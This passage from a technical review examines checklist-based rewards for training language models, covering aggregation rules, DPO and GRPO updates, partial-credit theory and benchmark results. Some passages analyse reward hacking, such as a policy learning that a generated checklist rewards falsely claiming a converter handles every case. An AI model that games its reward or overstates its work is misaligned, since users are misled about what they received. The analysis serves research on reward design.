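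| Email | HealthBench rule | Flipped item |
|---|---|---|
| Email A, no threat | 380/400 = 0.95 | 480/500 = 0.96 |
| Email A with an invented threat | 280/400 = 0.70 | 380/500 = 0.76 |
| Blank email | 40/400 = 0.10 | 140/500 = 0.28 |

Flipping raises the scores, most of all for answers that contain very little. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same increase on HealthBench, because their policy already avoided most of the penalised content. But the two rules always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order, since flipping adds 100 to every numerator and changes every denominator by the same amount. The choice therefore matters much more when someone reads a score as a measure of quality than when an algorithm only compares answers to one prompt.

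### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. The judge rules on each item separately, and a fixed formula combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer with the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. They prompt the judge to consider all the items "holistically", so the judge decides how much each one counts.

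The first version of the paper, from July 2025, compares the two using policies trained from Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, are means over four runs, with standard deviations.

| Model that wrote the lists | HealthBench, explicit | HealthBench, implicit | GPQA, explicit | GPQA, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
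| o3-mini | 25.6 | 31.1 | 33.3 ± 5.0 | 38.6 ± 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 31.9 | 30.3 ± 2.0 | 36.6 ± 1.9 |

Implicit aggregation scored higher than explicit aggregation in all four comparisons. On GPQA, the policy trained by explicit aggregation on GPT-4o's lists scored 30.3, the same as the untrained model. The size of implicit aggregation's advantage is less certain. On HealthBench it was 5.5 points with one set of lists and 2.1 with the other, and the table gives no error ranges for that benchmark. On GPQA, the two methods' error ranges overlap for o3-mini's lists.

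Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances each prompt's items better than fixed, hand-set weights do. That is plausible, but the experiment changes two things at once. Under implicit aggregation, the judge chooses the weights and also sees all the items together. Seeing them together could help it detect an answer that meets each item but doesn't make sense as a whole. An explicit sum with better weights might have closed some of the gap.

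Some later evidence supports judging the list as a whole. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looked at cases where easy items had made up for missing important ones, and found that scoring the same items as one list recovered nearly 40% of the loss. The same paper reports that most work still uses a weighted sum. One reason to keep the weighted sum is that a developer can see where an answer lost points. A single rating doesn't show this, and with only ten possible values, it will often be the same for answers that differ.

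### From scores to preference pairs

One way to train a policy on checklist scores is to turn them into preference pairs. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy writes two answers to each prompt, with sampling set to produce varied text. The judge and the programs score both, and the answer with the higher weighted average becomes the preferred one.

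The developers then discard 60% of the pairs, keeping those in which the two answers differ most on at least one item. Choosing pairs by the difference in total score worked about equally well. Discarding 90% of the pairs sharply reduced performance with either filter, which suggests that the policy also needs to learn from closer comparisons.

For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises the loss

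$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\kappa\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under the model before training, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and κ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training.

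The checklist score only determines which answer is $y^+$ in this formula, so a pair scored 0.95 and 0.93 gets the same label as a pair scored 1.0 and 0. With the landlord checklist that omits the request, DPO would treat the note that makes no request as the preferred email, and the label wouldn't show that its higher score came from a subject line.

In this setup, the judge finishes scoring before training starts, so it never scores the new kinds of answers the policy writes as it changes. The policy can still learn a bad habit that the labels happen to favor.

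### From scores to GRPO updates

Gunjal and colleagues and Dash and colleagues instead use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the current policy write new answers throughout training. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, 8 in Dash and colleagues' experiments. The algorithm then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

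Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers with checklist scores of 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.75 and their population standard deviation is about 0.177. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The two middle answers have no direct effect on the update, even though they meet three quarters of the checklist by weight.

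Only relative differences within the group matter. Four answers with scores of 0.90, 0.925, 0.925 and 0.95 have the same advantages as four whose scores are spaced in the same proportions over a wider range, even though all of them are good and the best is barely ahead. A small difference on a minor item, or a wrong verdict, can thus push the policy as hard as a large difference on the main item if it is the only difference in the group. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

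Some choices about the formula therefore also have no effect here. Dividing by the total weight scales every score in a group by the same factor, which cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. For the same reason, HealthBench's rule for penalties gives the same advantages as using the flipped items.

Standard GRPO applies the advantage to the entire answer. If email A scores higher than the rest of its group despite containing an invented threat, the update makes the threat more likely along with the request. To keep each update small, GRPO limits how far it pushes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). In Dash and colleagues' settings, the push stops once the new probability falls below 0.9 times or rises above 1.2 times the old one. They add no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so many small updates can still move the policy far from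 it.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

A weighted sum gives partial credit, so an answer that meets three of four items scores higher than one that meets two. The alternative is to give a reward of 1 if the answer meets every item and 0 otherwise. For the four answers above, the all-or-nothing rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the advantages are about −0.58 for each of the first three and 1.73 for the last. The complete answer stands out more clearly than it does with the weighted sum.

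If the fourth answer also scores only 0.75, the all-or-nothing rewards are all zero and the policy learns nothing. With partial credit, the three answers at 0.75 each get an advantage of about 0.58, and the one at 0.5 gets −1.73. The policy becomes less likely to produce the worst answer, but more likely to produce the other three, which are also incomplete. *Soft-SVeRL* also uses a compromise in which a complete answer earns 1 and an incomplete one earns the fraction of items it satisfies, multiplied by a constant.

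Dash and colleagues analyse when partial credit gives a better training signal than a judge's single verdict on the whole answer. They take all-or-nothing success as the true goal and ask which reward produces an update closer to the one a perfect judge would produce. They measure closeness by mean squared error, which combines random noise with bias, meaning consistent error in one direction.

A single verdict is noisy, but averaging the verdicts on $K$ items reduces the noise because some of the errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$. However, the average also rewards incomplete answers, and averaging over more items does not remove this bias.

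Their theorem treats complete and incomplete answers separately. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge approves a complete answer when asked for one verdict, and $q$ the probability that it rejects an incomplete one. Let $p'$ and $q'$ be the corresponding rates for single items. On complete answers, the checklist gives the better update whenever $p'$ is at least as large as $p$. On an incomplete answer that truly meets a share Δ of its items, the checklist is at least as good if

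$$\left(\Delta p' + (1-\Delta)(1-q')\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q.$$

The expression in the large brackets is the average checklist reward for an answer that deserves 0. One part comes from items the answer meets, and the other from items the judge credits by mistake. The right-hand side is how often the single verdict wrongly approves the answer.

Dash and colleagues estimated the four rates by having two open models judge answers from the untrained policy, then comparing the verdicts with the results of programs that check IFEval's constraints exactly.

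| Judge | *p* | *p′* | *q* | *q′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.477 | 0.873 | 0.662 | 0.717 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.709 | 0.712 |

Both judges recognised satisfied checklist items much more often than completely satisfactory answers, but they were at most slightly better at rejecting failed items than failed answers.

With the smaller judge's rates, the formula shows when partial credit becomes a problem. If an answer meets two items on a five-item list, its average reward is 0.52, the left-hand side is 0.32, and the right-hand side is 0.34, so the checklist still gives the better update. If the answer meets three, its average reward is 0.64. The square of this is 0.41, which already exceeds the right-hand side, so the single verdict is better however long the list is. The bias does the most damage on nearly complete answers, which presumably become more common as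 the policy improves.

Dash and colleagues also report that a stricter condition, based on bias alone, held for 81.5% of the sampled answers with both judges. This offers limited reassurance because, at the measured rates, an incomplete answer can satisfy the condition only if it meets less than a tenth of its constraints. Nearly all of the 81.5% must therefore be answers that met every constraint or none, and a perfect judge would give those the same reward with or without partial credit.

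The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The judge's errors on different items are independent. Dash and colleagues call this idealised, and errors that occur together reduce the benefit of averaging.
- The judge has the same error rates on every item, whether the item concerns a word count or the quality of an argument.
- An answer succeeds if and only if it meets every item, so a requirement missing from the list plays no part in the analysis.
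- The update compares each reward with a baseline that is the same for both kinds of judging. In GRPO the baseline is the group's own mean, so a bias that raises all the scores equally cancels out.

The theorem also applies to only one answer at a time, so it does not cover the main advantage of partial credit, which is that it can rank the answers in a group even when all of them fail.

Dash and colleagues then trained Command R7B with GRPO on about 56,000 prompts, using either checklist rewards or a single yes/no verdict on the whole answer. Before this training, the model scored 73.9% on IFEval. With the smaller judge, checklist rewards raised the score to 84.2% and the single verdict raised it to 80.8%. With the larger judge, the single verdict led to a slightly higher score than the checklist, 85.6% compared with 85.0%. These results fit the prediction that splitting a task into items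 helps most when the judge's overall verdicts are noisy, but they come from one small policy and a benchmark of mostly mechanical constraints.

The larger judge's result is still surprising, because by the measured rates it approved only 55% of complete answers. Dash and colleagues attribute this to the programs checking only the stated constraints, whereas the judge may also consider the content. In their example, a user asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing phrase. An answer that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the programs, but a judge may reject it because many people would class these as political fiction. The measurement counts such a rejection as an error, even though the user might agree with the judge.

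## What training on checklists improves

The best-documented gains from checklist training are in following instructions that contain several requirements. There is also evidence of gains in medicine, science and tool use. A higher benchmark score is weaker evidence of improvement when the benchmark counts "yes" verdicts from a model, since a policy trained to get "yes" verdicts from one model should also do well when another model is the judge.

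### Four ways of scoring a benchmark

| Scoring method | Benchmarks | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | InFoBench, HealthBench, most of FollowBench | A judge's verdicts on separate requirements |
| Program | IFEval, τ²-Bench, ToolSandbox, BFCL-V4 multi-turn | Automatic checks of the text or of what an agent did |
| Comparison | Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval | A judge's choice between two whole answers |
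| Known answer | GPQA Diamond, BFCL-V4 web search | A match with the correct answer |

Only the last three methods can show improvement beyond the kind of score the policy trained on. A gain on a checklist benchmark can be real, especially if experts wrote the test lists, but the benchmark can't reveal a fault missing from both the training and test lists. Scores based on programs or known answers don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they cover only what a machine can check. A comparison can penalise a fault that nobody wrote down, but its result also reflects the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

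*Autorubric* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 320 prompts with expert-written checklists, which raised its average checklist score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. This gain may establish little, because the same kind of score supplied the reward and the 81 prompts were also used to pick the best of ten checkpoints.

### Following instructions

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports a broader test, using five benchmarks and several alternative training signals. The trained model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts came from WildChat, after the developers removed conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. The 72-billion-parameter model that wrote the checklists also judged the answers.

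The developers kept the preference training nearly the same and changed the method for choosing the better answer. Two of the four alternatives to checklists were conventional reward models, Skywork with 27 billion parameters and ArmoRM with 8 billion. In the third, based on the earlier UltraFeedback method, the 72-billion-parameter judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty. In the fourth, the same judge gave each answer an overall score out of 100, averaged over 25 samples.

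| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Four ratings (UltraFeedback) | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Overall mark | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

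The FollowBench column again gives the hard satisfaction rate. Checklist training was the only method that improved all five scores. UltraFeedback's FollowBench score of 72.6 is doubtful, because the paper's results for it by difficulty level average 70.1. At three of the five levels, its results are identical to those for the overall mark, which suggests a copying error.

The FollowBench benchmark has five levels, each adding one constraint to the instruction. Checklist training raised the satisfaction rate from 87.4% to 88.6% at the first level and from 54.4% to 61.8% at the fifth. The training method's developers suggest that checklists encourage a model to pay attention to the whole instruction, and the larger gain on instructions with the most constraints fits that explanation.

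The comparison with the overall mark is the best evidence about the checklist itself, because the same model did the judging. Training on its labels lowered the InFoBench score by 2 points without a checklist and raised it by 6 with one. The checking programs explain only part of the difference, since checklists without them still did 3.5 points better than the overall mark on FollowBench. Extra judging is also unlikely to explain the difference on InFoBench, because checklists worked about as well there with three samples per item. For a five-item list, that is 15 numbers, compared with the 25 behind each overall mark.

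The IFEval gain is much less convincing. It comes mostly from the benchmark's "loose" scoring, which cleans up an answer slightly before checking it. Under strict scoring, the share of prompts with every constraint met went from 72.5% to 72.6%. Dash and colleagues trained a different policy with GRPO and raised its IFEval score by about ten points, which is better evidence that checklist rewards can improve a score computed by programs.

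Training the policy to copy the larger model's answers, instead of giving it feedback on its own, lowered its scores on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 51.3 to 32.6. But when training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, imitating WildChat answers led to a higher FollowBench score than checklist training did, 55.8 against 51.7. Checklist training barely changed the base model's Arena-Hard score, which went from 19.6 to 19.4. The consistent gains from checklists have therefore been shown only for a policy that already follows instructions fairly well.

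### Where a reward model did better

Training on Skywork's labels produced a much higher AlpacaEval score than training on checklists, 44.8 against 36.2. The score is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4. In the version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, Skywork's lead shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.4 (41.5 against 37.1), and the policies trained with ArmoRM and the four ratings also score higher than the checklist policy.

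Skywork leads by only half a point on Arena-Hard, but by 1.9 points after a correction for style. Skywork, the best reward model, therefore led on both benchmarks that compare whole answers, with or without the corrections. The claim in the paper's title holds for instructions with explicit constraints, but much less well for general conversation.

Still, the checklist policy improved on its starting point on all four measures. Its corrected scores rose from 42.8 to 48.4 on Arena-Hard and from 36.2 to 37.1 on AlpacaEval. The judges had no checklist, so the policy must have learned something more general than how to meet listed items. The Arena-Hard gain is stronger evidence of this, because the AlpacaEval gain of less than one point could easily be noise.

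### The RewardBench puzzle

The developers also tested the checklist scores directly on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known preference. It measures how often a scoring method ranks the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would get 50%.

Specialised reward models scored higher than checklists in most categories. In reasoning, Skywork scored 98.1, ArmoRM 97.3 and checklists 88.5. In Chat Hard, which covers difficult conversations, checklists scored 80.7, between ArmoRM's 76.8 and Skywork's 89.9. But policies trained with either reward model did worse on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench than policies trained with checklists.

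*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier findings that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, but does not settle why. Part of the reason may be that RewardBench tested different checklists from those used in training. The RewardBench checklists were written without reference to candidate answers, whereas the training checklists came from the candidate-based method, which had produced a better policy on FollowBench. RewardBench may therefore understate how good the training checklists were.

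Training also requires something different of a scoring method than RewardBench does. In training, the method has to rank two answers from the same policy, and the developers had already discarded the most similar pairs. A method that often misjudges close pairs would therefore score lower on RewardBench but might do little harm in training.

The results are less puzzling given what each policy was rewarded for. The policy trained with Skywork, which predicts preferences well, did best on the benchmarks that measure preferences, while the checklist-trained policy did best on those that count how many requirements a response meets, since that is what checklists reward.

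A checklist can also improve a judge without making it as accurate as a specialised reward model. Gunjal and colleagues built 3,027 pairs, each with a clinician-approved medical answer and a version that OpenAI's o3 had made worse, for example by removing a warning or adding outdated information. Judges of every size they tried chose the better answer more often with a checklist, and the smaller judges improved most. This test somewhat favours checklists, because some of the changes are omissions that a checklist written from a good answer would catch.

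Checklists had their weakest RewardBench result on safety, where they scored 71.4, compared with 93.0 for Skywork and 90.5 for ArmoRM. A checklist written from a dangerous request will probably describe a helpful answer to it, so a refusal would meet few of the items. The developers say their method is not meant to replace safety training.

### Medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues report that training on checklists gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond over training on a judge's unaided rating from 1 to 10. GPQA accuracies were between 30% and 40%, so the 7% gain is only two or three percentage points.

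The unaided judge in that comparison had neither a checklist nor the reference answer that the generator used to write the checklist. Their smaller HealthBench experiment compared checklists written with and without references, so it can separate the effect of the checklist from that of the reference. In the table, the judge receives the reference directly when there is no checklist, and the generator receives it when there is one.

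| | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a checklist | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a checklist | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A checklist adds 8.1 points when there is no reference answer and 4.2 when there is one. The reference alone helps almost as much as the checklist alone. This suggests that a checklist helps partly by showing a weak judge what a good answer contains, which a reference answer can also do. Training the policy to copy expert answers gave only 20.4%.

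In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both during training and on HealthBench, so some of the 31% gain may be specific to that judge. The GPQA gain is smaller but better evidence of improvement, because the policy has to choose the correct option on a multiple-choice question.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge used in training. The checklist's advantage in the final score was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Checklists helped the smallest judge most, as in the test with medical pairs, but the benefit did not shrink steadily as judges got larger.

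Checklists may help a little even on tasks whose answers a program can verify. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares checklist rewards with rewards based only on the verified answer, and finds average gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points on visual benchmarks. For some checklist items, the judge only extracts the policy's prediction from the response, and a separate tool scores that prediction.

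### Using tools over several turns

When a model gives a single answer, the judge has only one text to read. But an agent that books flights or searches databases may exchange many messages with a user and call several tools between them, so its checklist has to cover what should happen along the way.

In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) derive these checklists from recorded runs. They filtered 310,000 synthetic tool-use dialogues down to 30,000, removing faulty ones first with rules and then with GPT-5. They trained an 8-billion-parameter base model to imitate 8,000 of these and set aside another 8,000, all with several turns and steps, for reinforcement learning.

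For each turn of a recorded run, GPT-5 infers what the user wanted and which outcomes were necessary, then writes yes/no items about them. This costs about $0.10 per run. Each item identifies the passage it came from and the kind of step to examine, and gives the condition for passing and examples of failure. It also has a weight and lists any items the agent must satisfy first.

In one example conversation about buying a van, the monthly cost exceeds the user's $500 target. The assistant's reply passes the checklist item if it offers at least one way to lower the cost and contains neither a caption nor hashtags. The item is strict, meaning that the conversation ends early if the assistant fails it, because the recorded user's next message would make sense only if the assistant had handled this turn properly.

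Zhang and colleagues simulated more than 5,000 tools because building working versions would have been expensive. If the policy makes exactly the same call as in the recorded run, it receives the recorded response. Otherwise, a language model generates a plausible response, using the dialogue's other tool calls as examples. The same model, which has 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active at a time, also judges the checklist items after each step.

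The judge identifies the step at which the agent met each checklist item, so the reward could go to that step, to the turn or to the whole run. Rewarding individual steps produced the fastest early progress, but training then collapsed sooner and more severely. Rewarding the whole run was slower and more stable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors by the judge and the simulated tools, which affect training updates more often when rewards are assigned to smaller parts of a run. They kept the detailed items but gave each run a single reward, the average of its weighted scores over all turns. Comparing 48 runs per prompt worked better than comparing 24.

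| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-V4 multi-turn | BFCL-V4 web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first imitation stage | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| Further imitation on the second 8,000 runs | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| Checklist rewards on the second 8,000 runs | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| 8-billion-parameter reasoning model | 32.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 65.5 |
| The judge model | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

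Checklist training clearly beat further imitation of the same runs on all these tests, none of which uses the training checklists. The policy also scored higher than its own judge in three of the four columns. Checking one item is easier than carrying out the task, and the items also give the policy information from GPT-5 and the recorded runs.

On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, the policy still scored below both comparison models. Zhang and colleagues point out that its training runs had at most 30 turns, while the benchmark can require up to 200. They then trained the reasoning model on 5,000 synthetic dialogues made for the benchmark, which raised its average from 32.0 to 41.4, compared with 32.8 for imitation. The telecoms score rose from 22.4 to 37.0 even though the training data did not cover that domain.

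The experiment didn't compare checklists with another reward, such as a single verdict on the whole run. It shows that reinforcement learning with checklists can beat imitation, but not how much of the benefit comes from the checklists rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Use by laboratories

Some developers have used checklists to train models for release. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on its model of the same name, describes a judge model that evaluates responses to general tasks using a separate checklist for each prompt. For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek used rule-based rewards. It trained the model on all these tasks in a single stage with GRPO, so readers can't tell from the benchmark results how much the checklists contributed.

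Checklists also suit research reports, which have no single correct text. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to search, cite sources and write long answers, using a weighted checklist for each question. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar reward but trains a judge to apply it, because asking a large model about every item would take dozens of calls per report. The judge learns first from a stronger model's scores and explanations, then through reinforcement learning. It gives each item one of three grades, which the developers convert to yes or no so that a partly met requirement earns nothing. They report that this conversion makes the reward more discriminating and speeds up training.

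*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in accounts of how developers trained Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, mainly for tasks that are hard to verify. It cautions that the developers have only partly documented these practices.

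## What generated checklists miss of the user's intent

Researchers can look for gaps in generated checklists before any training. They can compare them with checklists people wrote for the same instructions, or test whether a judge that follows a generated checklist picks the answer people prefer.

### Three kinds of requirement

Stated requirements are written in the instruction, such as a request for three reasons or for code without loops. Implied requirements follow from the situation but aren't written down. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Similarly, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents has to avoid jargon. Personal preferences can differ between people who type the same instruction. For example, two tenants who ask for an email to their landlord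 may disagree about whether it should sound warm or curt.

A generator can find stated requirements by reading the instruction. It can find implied ones only if it also has some knowledge of the situation and applies it. No amount of reasoning about the instruction will reveal the user's personal preferences, because the instruction does not contain that information.

### RubricBench

RubricBench tests whether a checklist leads a judge to the better of two answers. It has 1,147 pairs with a known human preference, taken from three existing benchmarks and covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind *CM2*) looked for pairs in which the worse answer looks better. In many, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident or at least one and a half times as long. They also kept pairs with complicated instructions or reasoning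 errors that the final answer can hide.

Two annotators independently wrote yes/no items for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and kept only the items they agreed on. Most of the finished lists have four to six items.

In the main experiment, each judge chose between the two answers without a checklist, with a checklist it had written from the instruction, and with the human one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where random guessing would score 50.

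| Judge | No checklist | Own checklist | Human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash reached 58% with its own checklists, 27 points less than with the human-written ones. The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven judges. Every judge except DeepSeek-V3.2 gained less than 7 points from writing its own checklist compared with using none.

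The gap between human and generated checklists was smallest for instruction following. With one method of writing and applying checklists, human checklists added 11 points on these tasks for Gemini 3 Flash and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 28 and 18 in chat. Instruction-following tasks tend to state their requirements, so this fits the idea that generators mainly miss implied requirements.

A smaller test measured the effects of the checklist and the judge separately. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human checklists, but only 61% of the time with checklists written by Gemini. With Gemini as the judge, accuracy was 83% and 54%. Using human checklists instead of Gemini's raised accuracy by about 30 points, while using human judges instead of Gemini raised it by 7 to 9.

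Generating more checklists did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 sampled checklists instead of 4, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57%. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two items drawn at random from each human checklist.

Human checklists may work better because the annotators' guidelines told them to include implied requirements, which a generator's prompt may not do. *Support Vector Rubrics* provides some evidence against this explanation. It reran the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B and a prompt that asked for inferred requirements and likely failures as well as stated requirements. The judge still scored only 59.0% with its own checklists, compared with 83.1% with the human ones.

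Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, so the 27-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary requests. Their generators also had only the instruction to work from, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gap generators would close if they also had candidate answers or a reference answer.

### Comparing the items

Zhang and colleagues also compared the checklists item by item. Let $M$ be the number of items on the human checklist and $H$ the number of these that match at least one generated item. Let $K$ be the number of generated items and $U$ the number that match no human item. Then

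$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{M}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{U}{K}.$$

Two items match only if they check the same thing and would accept or reject essentially the same answers. A language model decided which items matched, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200.

Suppose a person writes four items for the landlord email: it asks for the heating to be repaired before Friday, says that the heating has been off since Monday, says when someone will be home, and is polite. The original generated list required the email to mention the heating, mention Friday, be polite, be under 120 words and have a subject line. Only politeness appears on both lists, because "mentions the heating" is too broad to match either human item about the heating. So recall is 1/4, and the hallucination rate is 4/5.

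The five generation methods that Zhang and colleagues measured did somewhat better on recall:

| Method | Items per list | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

Even CheckEval, the best method, missed nearly half of the human items. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it did best because it starts from general criteria that people chose.

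"Hallucination rate" is a misleading name, because an item can be valid without matching anything on the human list, such as one that expects an email to have a subject line. The annotators wrote down only essential conditions, so even a good list will have many unmatched items if it is long. If a 15-item list had one match for each of five human items, its recall would be 100% but its hallucination rate would be 67%. Length doesn't fully explain high rates, though, since TICK's lists are short and its rate is 74%.

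Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues suggests that far fewer items are irrelevant. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each item was from 1 to 5, where 1 meant irrelevant or invented. It gave a 1 to 17.9% of the generated items and 10.1% of the human ones. A model may rate items written by other models too highly, but 17.9% is still far below 70%.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared generated checklists with the physicians' checklists in HealthBench. A combined measure of recall and precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 when the definition of a match changed. Recall scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods under one definition than for estimating the share of a user's requirements that a generator finds.

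### Testing what the items do

Skalnes and colleagues propose a test that avoids matching items. They had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to 105 HealthBench questions, changing each answer as little as possible until it met every item on a generated checklist. They then scored the edited answers on the physicians' checklists. If an answer failed four of the physicians' items before the edit and three after, the improvement is 1/4.

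Skalnes and colleagues tested whether editing answers to satisfy generated checklists also improved their scores on checklists written by physicians. Checklists from Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, produced no improvement, while those from Opus 5, a much stronger model, produced a small but statistically significant one. When the researchers had answers edited to fail the generated items, scores on the physicians' checklists fell substantially. The generated checklists were therefore useful for detecting damage to an answer, but much less useful for improving it.

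This is a warning for training on generated checklists, but GPT-5.6-Terra is a strong model, and its answers probably already met most of the obvious requirements. A small policy has more to gain from a list of obvious requirements, which may be why training on generated checklists raised HealthBench scores for both Gunjal and colleagues and Li and colleagues.

*RubricRAG* found that generated medical checklists captured some of the broad intent of the human ones, but not their fine detail or clinical grounding. Showing the generator a few example checklists helped only modestly.

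### Requests that need a different kind of answer

A generator usually assumes that a good answer carries out the request. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the request is not feasible. A user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL, a standard query language, into MongoDB's format and handles all cases.

The human checklist requires the answer to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, to define which queries it supports and which it excludes, and to implement that subset. The generated checklist requires complete coverage, as well as a particular code library and design pattern, neither of which the user mentioned.

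Answer A gives a partial converter but claims that it handles everything. Answer B explains that a full converter isn't feasible and offers code for a limited set of queries. B is better under the human checklist because A misleads the user about what the code can do. But A passes the generated checklist as an implementation, while B fails it for being incomplete. Training with the generated checklist's verdict as the reward would make the false claim more likely.

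Real answers may not divide this neatly. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues describe two answers to the same request, one that doesn't compile and one that leaves the conversion logic as comments. A checklist item about feasibility would not be enough to choose between them.

In another example, the user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. As a single deposit with interest added yearly, the money would grow to about 291,000 at 3% but 519,000 at 5%. The generated checklist favors an answer that assumes 3% and calculates correctly. The human checklist requires the answer to point out what is missing, ask for it, and avoid calculating from a guess.

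The last of those requirements is debatable. Some users would prefer an estimate that clearly states its assumption and then asks for the actual rate, but that answer would fail the human-written item. Here the annotators went beyond what the situation implies and decided something that depends on personal preference.

Generated checklists did worst on safety. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer in 25% to 29% of the safety pairs with generated checklists, compared with about 90% with human ones. In one case, a user requests fetishistic fiction about a real celebrity. The human checklist requires a refusal, while the generated one requires the sensory details. The refusal reflects a developer's policy more than the user's intent, so this failure isn't quite the same as missing what the user wants. Safety pairs make up 7% of RubricBench and account for about 4.6 points of Gemini 3 Flash's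 27-point gap between human and generated checklists.

### Items learned from preferences

*Support Vector Rubrics* tries to close the gap with a bank of 1,024 reusable checklist items learned from about 36,600 human preference pairs. For each new instruction, a small trained network selects six items, each with a learned weight. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with these items and 83.1% with the human checklists.

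The two sources reached these totals by different routes. They led to different verdicts on 307 pairs, of which the learned items got 152 right and the human checklists 155. The pairs that only the human checklists got right show what the bank lacks:

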